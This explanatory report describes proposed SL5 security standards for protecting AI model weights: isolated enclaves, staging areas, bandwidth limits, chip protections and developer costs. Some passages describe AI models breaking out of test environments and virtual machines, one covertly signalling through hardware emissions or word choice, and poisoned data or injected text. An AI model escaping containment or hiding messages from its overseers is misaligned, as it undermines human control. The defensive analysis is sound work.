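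The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as new buildings and chips. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. That may be too late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's introduction to the project, predicts that AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5, unless developers change course.

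Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with several years, up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. Their main example of a defender is a company close to fully automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This helps explain the draft's most drastic rule, which bars the SL5 network from connecting to any outside network. A model that runs only on that network cannot answer customers over the internet.

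The SL5 network holds research code, experiments and less sensitive models. It also contains one or more weight enclaves, which are isolated subnetworks for systems that need direct access to protected weights. These systems train a model, adjust it with further training (fine-tuning), run it to answer requests (inference), or study its internal workings (mechanistic interpretability).

The SL5 network can extend to several cities over encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryptors from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose it. The use of two encryptors comes from the same NSA program that sets the rules for SecureView's nested tunnels. An enclave, however, must stay in one building, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Staff must move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives.

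The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped", but it uses the term loosely. Each enclave has a controlled connection to the SL5 network, which carries code and requests in and answers out.

### How code and data enter

A researcher who wants to try a new fine-tuning method on a protected model would have to work roughly as follows:

1. The researcher writes the code on the SL5 network and tries it on a less sensitive model.
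2. Other staff test and evaluate the code, and the organization adds a cryptographic signature.
3. The signed code enters the enclave, where the chips check the signature before running it.
4. The results return to the SL5 network over a link with limited capacity.

Nobody may write or edit code interactively inside the enclave. RAND's report illustrates the danger with the example of a program that reads a single weight from a given position. A user who can run the program repeatedly can copy the whole model, even though the program looks harmless.

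The rule would be hard to apply to all AI research, especially if models write and run thousands of experiments. The draft therefore allows unreviewed code on the SL5 network outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. A model in an enclave can propose an experiment, but the experiment runs outside the enclave.

Data from outside must first go to a staging area, a set of computers physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it there and quarantine anything suspicious, and people then review all or a sample of the quarantined material. A staging area does the same job as a guard that checks files moving up to a classified network, but besides viruses it must catch training examples that secretly teach a model harmful behavior and text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available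 tools cannot reliably catch such content from a sophisticated attacker. They require the staging area anyway and ask developers to fund research on better detection.

### Rooms and people

Every computer on the SL5 network must be in a Red Zone, even one in a branch office far from the data center. Red Zones follow the US rules for rooms that hold Top Secret intelligence, like those that house JWICS terminals. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio emissions, and entrances with two interlocking doors. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones, and it bans windows unless a safety code requires them.

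The equipment racks in an enclave need additional shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding is there partly in case an advanced model tries to send a covert message by varying its hardware's emissions. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if it is encrypted, whereas the rules for classified rooms require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

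The draft assigns each employee one of five sensitivity levels. Two people must approve critical operations on protected models, and at least one must have the highest level, SenL-5. Two authorized people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort.

Taken literally, these rules require every researcher on the SL5 network, even one who never uses an enclave, to hold SenL-5 clearance or work beside an escort all day. NetTop similarly required each user to have a clearance for the highest network on the machine. But the draft describes SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights, presumably a small group, so the draft will probably have to make an exception for ordinary researchers.

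Companies also lack some of the government's powers. They can ask employees to complete a disclosure form like the one for a security clearance, but can check their answers only against sources that private employers may legally use. A company's own security chief accredits its Red Zones, whereas an agency official accredits a classified system. Thiergart and colleagues list both arrangements as open questions. Self-accreditation seems the weaker of the two, because a security chief may face pressure from an employer racing its competitors.

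### Similarities to single-level networks

Much of the design would be familiar to the operators of SIPRNet or JWICS:

| SL5 standard | Closest counterpart for classified data | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 network | A separate network for one level | A company approves it |
| Encrypted links between sites | Encryptors on long-distance lines | Two suppliers' devices on each link |
| Staging area | A guard for upward transfers | It must also detect data that could corrupt a model |
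| Weight enclave | A more highly classified network | Its answers constantly flow down |
| Signed code only | Lists of approved software | Even researchers' own code needs approval |
| Limit on outgoing bandwidth | None that works for documents | The size of the secret provides the protection |

The SL5 network also brings back the problem of needing several computers. A workstation like NetTop, which connects to an isolated network and the internet at once, would break the rule against outside connections. A researcher who wants to look something up online must use a separate computer in a Black Zone, an area with no network path to protected information.

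The enclave departs most clearly from the single-level model in how it releases answers. The program that writes an answer has read the weights, and the answer goes to a less protected network, which the multilevel rule forbids as a write-down. On a classified network, a guard or a human reviewer would have to inspect each answer before release, which would make the model almost unusable. The SL5 standard instead allows answers to leave and limits how much data can leave with them.

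The enclave also can't run ordinary commercial software as freely as single-level computers can. The standard controls which programs run there because a hostile program with access to the weights could try to send them out disguised as answers.

### The bandwidth limit

The limit works because the weights are much larger than the answers that people need. If a file contains *S* bytes and the outgoing link carries *B* bits per second, an attacker who uses the entire link needs

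*t* = 8*S* / *B*

seconds to copy it. The following times assume a model with 1 terabyte of weights, stored at 16 bits per weight, and an attacker who never loses access to the link.

| What the attacker copies | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| All the weights, rounded to 4 bits each | 250 gigabytes | 23 days | 33 minutes |
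| A quarter of the rounded weights | 62.5 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 8 minutes |
| One page of text | 2,000 bytes | 0.016 seconds | 0.000016 seconds |

At 4 bytes per token, the slower link can still carry about 31,000 tokens of text per second, enough for about 625 AI agents that each write 50 tokens per second. Developers can support more agents by keeping some output inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, for example, removing the long reasoning that many models write before they answer. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output, the same link can serve about 6,250 agents.

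The limit must be in hardware, such as a cable or network device that cannot transmit any faster, so that an attacker who takes over every computer in the enclave still cannot exceed it. Monitoring adds protection because copying the weights in 93 days would leave no capacity for anyone else. An attacker who hides the theft in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 25 years.

The limit also protects only the inner boundary. Weights that cross it arrive on the SL5 network, so the attacker still has to get them out of a Red Zone.

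No comparable limit would protect classified documents. At 1 megabit per second, 250,000 diplomatic cables of 10,000 characters each could be sent out in less than six hours. A link that took 93 days to send a single page would carry one bit every eight minutes, which is too slow for anyone to work over. Even one sentence from a document may be worth stealing, whereas RAND doubts that 1 percent of a model's weights would be much use to anyone. This is why guards inspect what a document contains, and why the designers of the NRL Pump worried about leaks of a few bits per second.

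### How strict the limit should be

The draft standard does not set a number. RAND's SL4 benchmark suggests that total output over a year should not exceed about 5 percent of the size of the weights, although RAND says the threshold needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 400 tokens per second. A 1-megabit-per-second link would take 93 days to send 1 terabyte, and could send nearly 4 terabytes in a year, about 80 times the suggested limit. It would meet the 5 percent threshold only for a model of at least about 79 terabytes.

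RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both can be right, depending on the work. A researcher who needs a short answer or a test score would hardly notice a tight limit, but one exporting detailed records of a model's internal activity would soon reach it.

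The limit may also make it impossible to train one model across several data centers, because the sites usually have to exchange updates that can be about as large as the model itself. At 1 megabit per second, exchanging a terabyte would take 93 days. A courier who delivered it on a drive in eight hours would average about 280 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by drive as a speculative solution for some kinds of training.

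### When the limit fails

The limit relies on the weights being much larger than the necessary output, which several developments could undermine. Models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, so a thief doesn't need to copy the weights at full precision. Many models also consist of "experts", only some of which handle each token, so part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. By that rule, a 1-terabyte model has an effective size of at most 100 gigabytes, an amount that would take about nine days to cross a 1-megabit-per-second link. RAND warns that the method may stop working altogether if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

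Legitimate output may also grow. Video takes far more data than text, and a company might want its best model to write huge amounts of training data for other models.

An attacker who combines several small data allowances can copy a model much faster than any one of them would permit. RAND's example for SL3 lets each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month and caps the number of accounts at perhaps 50. One researcher would need 83 years to copy a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or five months for a 4-bit copy. Similarly, if four enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1-megabit-per-second link, an attacker could take a different quarter from each and finish in 23 days instead of 93.

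Limiting a link's bandwidth does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a description of a better training method might fit on a few pages. RAND has published a separate framework for protecting such algorithmic insights, which has its own five security levels and lists 44 ways to steal the insights.

An attacker who can collect a model's outputs may not need its weights, because another model can be trained to imitate those outputs, a technique called distillation. A 1-megabit-per-second link can carry nearly a trillion tokens in a year, which would be a large training set. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count outputs among the assets to protect.

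The limit also applies only to the network connection. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and staff must sometimes carry weights between enclaves on drives. The two-person rules and device searches have to prevent theft on such media, much as the military had to control flash drives and CDs on its classified networks.

### Protecting weights inside the chip

The weights are most exposed during use, because accelerators, the chips that run the model, have to decrypt them. In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the accelerator, and an attacker who takes over that processor may be able to read the accelerator's memory.

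The SL5 standard requires the accelerator itself to control which parts of its memory the rest of the server may read. The accelerator must decrypt data only internally, encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, and resist physical tampering. It must also prove to other machines that it is running approved software, as HAP workstations did with their security chips.

Even with signature checks, an attacker might run approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one operation could copy weights into a temporary area and another could export that area's contents. To prevent this, the accelerator could accept only approved sequences of operations, or engineers could merge each sequence into one program and verify it as a whole.

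Existing chips do not meet all these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected part of the server's main processor, and manufacturers do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. Developers have to ask for new features years in advance, before manufacturers finish designing the chips.

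Some partial protections are already available or under study. Anthropic describes confidential inference, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt data, as one part of its work to protect weights. *CloakLM* (2026) addresses the weights that remain readable in an accelerator's memory. Common software stores these weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which makes them easier to reconstruct. CloakLM breaks up the blocks and rearranges the pieces.

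*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a more ambitious device, a secure weight module that would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. The module would run no general-purpose software and accept only a few kinds of request. In 2024, RAND recommended developing something similar. If the module worked, most staff and computers in the building would be unable to read the weights, and the strictest protection could be limited to the module instead of covering the whole building.

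### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 data center with a narrower purpose, which is to run trained models and protect them from the most capable states. The SL5 standard has to accommodate researchers who constantly change their code, but this center would use fixed software and include only the features it needs.

The design divides the data center into partitions and uses one-way data diodes. Messages between partitions follow formally verified protocols, which designers have mathematically proved to have certain properties. RAND wants designers to apply this approach at every stage, from the initial concept to the circuits.

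Requests have to go in and answers have to come out, so diodes cannot make the whole service one-way. They can give each direction its own path, so that an attacker cannot use the incoming path to send data out. A one-way path gives the sender no confirmation that a message has arrived, which is the problem the NRL Pump tried to solve in the 1990s.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar conclusions about four months earlier. Comer works at RAND, and Young is a security consultant. They began with the losses that a data center must prevent, rather than a list of possible attacks, and removed every step and feature the data center did not need. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict limits on what may enter, and it tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose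 data center has "limited upside", and compared their design to a factory.

Like a separation kernel, the design is easier to verify because its functions are few and fixed. Designers may be able to prove that the outgoing path carries only correctly formatted answers, but not that an answer is free of hidden information. A hostile program that can read the weights could encode a few bits of them in its choice of words, and only a limit on the amount of output would restrict that leak.

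RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the center unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government agency might accept an older model and slow answers in return for strong protection, but a company that updates its products every few weeks probably would not.

RAND says organizations can build such a center today with proven technologies. This is consistent with its 2024 view that SL5 was out of reach, because the new design does less and so avoids many of the hardest problems. But RAND also recommends that organizations begin detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on the individual technologies rather than experience with a finished center.

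### Zones in NIST's draft guidance

NIST has begun to write security guidance for AI data centers in general. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, adapt NIST's earlier work on supercomputers. NIST released this draft, numbered SP 800-239, in July and accepted comments until September 25. It divides a data center into four zones:

- The computing zone trains and runs models on accelerators.
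- The data storage zone holds training data, models and other files.
- The access zone connects users and outside networks to the data center.
- The management zone contains the systems that administrators use to configure and monitor everything else.

These zones group equipment by function, whereas security domains group it by the sensitivity of its data. The weights can be files in the storage zone and also be in the computing zone while a model runs, and an administrator in the management zone may control both. Dividing a data center into the four zones therefore does not isolate the weights, although it shows where traffic could pass through a checkpoint. A weight enclave would need parts of several zones, including the accelerators that use the weights, the storage that holds them and the tools that manage both.

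Guo and Tomlinson also describe a more open data center than the SL5 standard permits. Its storage may fetch company documents or database records from other systems while a model prepares an answer, and may share models with outside parties. On an SL5 network, outside documents would have to pass through the staging area before the model could use them.

The NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a related project. The SL5 draft concentrates on several of these because secure buildings, trustworthy suppliers and staff vetting take a long time to arrange.

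## What a separate weight network costs an AI developer

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both isolated some of their systems, but neither appears to have announced a complete research network like the one in the SL5 draft. Both companies have publicly described security measures and delays but have said very little about money. The largest burden is probably slower research rather than extra computers.

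### What developers have disclosed

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic began to limit outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights. Security systems can block a transfer that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and hopes to make them so low that a thief would struggle to copy a model before someone noticed. It also requires two people to authorize access to weights. These measures were part of a package of more than 100 controls, which was less ambitious than SL5 because it was aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Setting the limits had the side benefit of making Anthropic find out what data was leaving its systems.

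Anthropic then studied full isolation. *Previous goals*, its archive of safety targets, includes a February 2026 proposal for a "mock secure research environment", a very small simulation of the company's main work under extreme security. The simulation would have isolated networks, matching physical security and "green lines" (limited remote connections). Anthropic planned to list the necessary components and estimate costs and timelines by mid-May, but postponed this to the end of September so that staff could first work on broader security improvements. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

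In October, Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype and run workloads in it to test how much productivity it would lose. It did not publish the result. It worked mostly on the computing environment and did little on physical security. It still planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. Anthropic removes some details from its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so it may know much more about the cost than outsiders do.

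OpenAI's early measures are known mainly from the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* cites a Financial Times report that the company kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and restricted what teams on some projects could tell each other. "Parts" could mean a few servers with encryption keys or most of the research network.

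OpenAI's 2026 statements concern a different danger, models that break out of their test environments. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company cut riskier workloads off from the internet and required stronger sandboxes, which are confined environments for untrusted code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other workloads were waiting to move to the new environments.

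A second incident, in September, stopped OpenAI's top training work for 11 days. The company then replaced live web access in all frontier training with a stored copy of the web (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). OpenAI said full isolation was not yet possible because tests still needed some outside connections. Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations on October 9.

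Isolating a model from the internet doesn't by itself protect its weights from theft, because the model may train on a network where hundreds of employees can copy its files. But isolating models and isolating weights both cut researchers off from outside tools and data, so OpenAI's experience is relevant to the burden of a separate weight network.

The best available evidence about Google DeepMind's security is an outsider's reading of its published plans. Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That was DeepMind's commitment, and its actual security may be stronger.

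Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have disclosed how many accelerators it has isolated, how tight its outbound limits are or what the work has cost.

### What the developer has to duplicate

A separate weight network needs its own version of most things that a developer already has:

| Resource | What the isolated network needs | Why the existing one is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations and rooms | A second computer for each user, in a hardened room | A shared computer would connect the network to the outside |
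| Identity system | Its own accounts, login servers and security keys | An attacker who took over a shared login server could enter both networks |
| Code | Repositories, build servers and copies of public software packages | Programs inside cannot download anything from the internet |
| Monitoring | Log storage, alarms and analysts | Logs sent outside would use up the outgoing link and might contain secrets |
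| Support | Vetted administrators, code reviewers and guards | Most existing staff would need an escort |
| Accelerators | Chips, cables and spares | A machine on both networks would join them |
| Weights | A copy in every enclave that uses the model | No network may directly connect two enclaves |

AI programs typically depend on many public software packages, and each update has to pass through the staging area before anyone inside the network can use it. Managing these updates takes constant attention, and security fixes arrive late. Malicious updates are delayed too, which gives people elsewhere time to discover them first.

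Physical security also needs people at every site. Thiergart and colleagues base their hardened rooms on US rules that require someone to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if secret material is locked in approved containers, and within five if it is not. A branch office with ten researchers would need the same response as a data center. The two-person rule is a smaller nuisance, since a researcher who wants to work late needs a colleague to stay too.

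The weights are cheap to duplicate because a terabyte of storage costs very little, but each copy gives a thief another target. Training produces many copies because a long run regularly saves checkpoints so that it can restart after a failure. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Some copies may be in less secure places. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A developer would have to find and delete such copies before an enclave could protect the model.

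### Costs that defense offices did not face at this scale

Analysts on SIPRNet mostly use standard programs that change a few times a year, but AI researchers change their programs all day. Under the SL5 draft, every change that touches a protected model needs testing and a signature. If 300 researchers each submitted two such changes a day and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 150 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 19 people.

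AI agents could submit far more changes than people do. AI reviewers might keep up with them, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to fool an AI reviewer. Letting unreviewed code run on the SL5 network outside the enclaves avoids much of this review, but it does not help a researcher who needs to test an idea on the protected model itself.

Agents also need tools and data on the network where they run. A person on a classified network can look something up on another computer, but an agent can use only what is on its own network. OpenAI's stored copy of the web solves part of this problem, but it goes out of date and cannot run live services. The vendor of a coding tool or database would have to agree to install a copy inside the network. AI developers have one advantage over other isolated organizations because they can run their own models there.

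The developer also needs to monitor the agents. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, so monitoring agents that run on 10,000 accelerators would take the equivalent of about 2,000 more. A developer would probably want this monitoring even without a separate network, so isolation adds only part of the expense, such as a second set of monitoring tools.

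During a training run, accelerators exchange more data than firewalls and other inspection devices can handle, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A developer therefore can't easily divide one training cluster into several domains with a guard between them. The whole cluster has to be inside one enclave, and the SL5 draft requires that enclave to be in one building. A developer with accelerators in several cities may have to choose between building a very large new site and training a smaller model.

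### Extra computers compared with lost time

The Air Force cost study gives a rough price for extra desktop computers. It put three PCs at $2,489 per user a year and one shared SecureView workstation at $901. For 500 employees who each use three networks, separate PCs would cost

500 × ($2,489 − $901) = $794,000

a year more than shared workstations. These are office computers at prices from around 2013, so the figure is only an indication of size.

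Now suppose that isolation costs each employee 10 percent of their working time. Assume also that a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year and that an hour is worth $300 to the company, including pay and overhead. The annual loss is

500 × 2,000 × 0.10 × $300 = $30 million,

or about 38 times the cost of the extra PCs. Both the 10 percent and the $300 are assumptions, not measurements. At a loss of 1 percent the cost would be $3 million, still nearly four times the cost of the PCs.

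The extra PCs cost as much as 5.3 hours of each employee's time a year, or about 76 seconds per working day. A developer should therefore choose equipment mainly by how much time it saves and how secure it is. A shared workstation can reduce the time people spend moving between computers, but it would not recover the whole $30 million because they would still have to wait for code reviews and data screening.

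### Accelerators on the wrong network

Splitting the accelerators may also be expensive, because neither network can use the other's spare accelerators. A developer with 10,000 accelerators might put 7,000 on an isolated network and leave 3,000 on an ordinary one that serves customers. If the isolated work later needs only 6,000 and customers need 4,000, the developer still has enough accelerators in total, but 1,000 sit idle on the isolated network while customers wait.

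If an accelerator costs $2 an hour and the mismatch lasts all year, the waste is

1,000 × 8,760 × $2 = $17.5 million.

The fleet size, the split, the shift and the hourly price are all assumptions. The result is a tenth of the $175 million that the whole fleet would cost at that price, and it excludes the profit lost on customers the company could not serve. Renting another 1,000 accelerators for those customers would avoid that loss and cost about $17.5 million, the same as the capacity that the split wastes.

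The developer could instead wipe the idle machines and move them to the other network. This is periods processing, the old practice of clearing a computer before using it at another security level. If a move took three days, idling 1,000 accelerators would cost $144,000. One move could recover nearly all of the $17.5 million, and even monthly moves would cost only about $1.7 million a year in idle time, plus labor. But a three-day move is too slow to follow daily changes in customer traffic.

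The risks of moving a wiped server depend partly on whether it is leaving or entering an enclave. A server that leaves may still contain weights or keys. Cutting the power clears an accelerator's working memory, but servers also have drives, firmware and small management computers that keep data. Malicious code can hide in the same places, so an attacker might infect a server on the ordinary network and wait for staff to move it into an enclave. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating these management computers as some of the most sensitive equipment in a data center, since an attacker who controls them may be able to spread across a whole cluster.

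The rooms also make it slower to reassign machines. A developer has to move an accelerator from an ordinary building to a hardened one before connecting it to the SL5 network. To reassign machines quickly, the developer has to put all of them in expensive hardened rooms from the start.

It is often easier to move work between the two networks than to move machines. Idle accelerators on the isolated network could run less sensitive experiments, which the SL5 draft permits there outside the enclaves, but they could not serve customer requests because the network has no outside connection. Idle machines on the ordinary network could never run the protected model. A developer that is unsure how to divide its fleet might therefore make the isolated part somewhat larger than it expects to need, if it has enough less-sensitive research to keep the spare machines busy.

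### The case for early preparation

Supporters of early preparation argue that much of it is cheap and keeps the option of isolation open. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, finds that building security features into a data center from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding them later. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short online post addressed to a company's head of security, suggests small steps, such as laying extra network cables and leaving them unconnected. It also suggests recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and finding a substitute for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia.

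The same post recommends testing secure ways to use the weights while researchers can still go back to the old method. If the first version is too slow, the security team can improve it without anyone losing much time. A company that waits for an emergency will have to make its engineers use whatever the security team can produce in a hurry.

Nevo applies the argument to national policy, saying that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress because nobody has to deploy them yet. But Nevo expects full SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, and recommends starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch.

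Early preparation is therefore cheap only until construction begins. Cables and site surveys cost little, but the SL5 Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within six months depends on hardened buildings and special chips that take years to obtain, so a developer has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need them.

### The objection that isolation slows research

Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalization of US government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Government clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. Thiergart helps lead the effort to make SL5 possible, so Thiergart was arguing for adapting government methods rather than abandoning isolation.

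Competition makes any delay more harmful to a developer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes Anthropic's argument that if one developer slows down to add safeguards and its rivals don't, that developer will fall behind and less responsible companies may take the lead. Nevo accepts that heavy spending on security puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't match it, and concludes that the government should help.

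A company can also lose its lead through theft. If research speed is proportional to working time, losing 10 percent of that time delays a year's work by about five weeks. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, isolation would break even for the company if it reduced the chance of such a theft that year by 20 percentage points. This simple comparison leaves out the harm that stolen weights could do to everyone else. Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of that harm, so isolation could be worthwhile for society at a much smaller reduction in risk than the company would need.

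The dispute is hard to settle because there is so little evidence on lost productivity. The most direct evidence is OpenAI's August statement that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI made those changes in a hurry after an incident, and its figures do not separate the effects of isolation from those of new monitoring and tests of the models' behavior. A network planned years in advance might cause less disruption, or it might cause more, since OpenAI had not isolated its systems completely.

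The pauses give only a very rough idea of the cost. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 idle accelerators would cost $480,000 a day, or about $5.3 million over 11 days. OpenAI has not said how many accelerators its pauses affected, and it may have used some of them for other work.

Defense agencies have written software on isolated networks for decades, so the work is clearly possible, but their experience doesn't show how much faster the same programmers would have been with an internet connection. Anthropic could provide a better estimate by publishing how long the same workloads took inside and outside its prototype. That estimate would still exclude the time people spend going through guarded doors, because the prototype largely left out physical security.

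### Access for outside researchers

Isolation may also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's models. If the weights are in an enclave, an outside researcher can send questions over a limited link but cannot easily study the model's internal workings. The researcher could run deeper tests inside the building, but under the SL5 draft would need either vetting or a constant escort from the company whose model is being tested.

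Outside testers also face stricter conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which include using hardened sandboxes without internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The rule is reasonable because ordinary network restrictions may no longer contain the models most capable of hacking, as security experts told Alspach (2026) for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. But a small university group may not be able to build such sandboxes.

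A developer can reduce the conflict between security and scrutiny. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them more access than outside testers usually get. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. Evaluators could perhaps use such a system to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company runs.

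### Virtualized access as a compromise

Virtual machines or thin clients could let a researcher use the isolated network and the internet from one desk. The SL5 draft forbids this, but a developer aiming for a lower security level might accept it. If moving between computers accounts for a quarter of the assumed 10 percent loss, using one workstation for both networks and eliminating that part of the loss would save the 500-employee company $7.5 million a year. It would save another $0.8 million on PCs.

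But every desk would then depend on the same hypervisor or access server, and one flaw could connect the internet to the isolated network. AI developers have a particular reason to worry about such flaws because their own models are good at finding them. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new training environment, the models found ways out of some of the virtual machines. OpenAI submitted fixes for the underlying software but expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

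A developer could limit the danger by using shared workstations only for less sensitive research and keeping them off any network that leads to a weight enclave. NSA initially placed a similar limit on NetTop, allowing its use only with networks at adjacent security levels.
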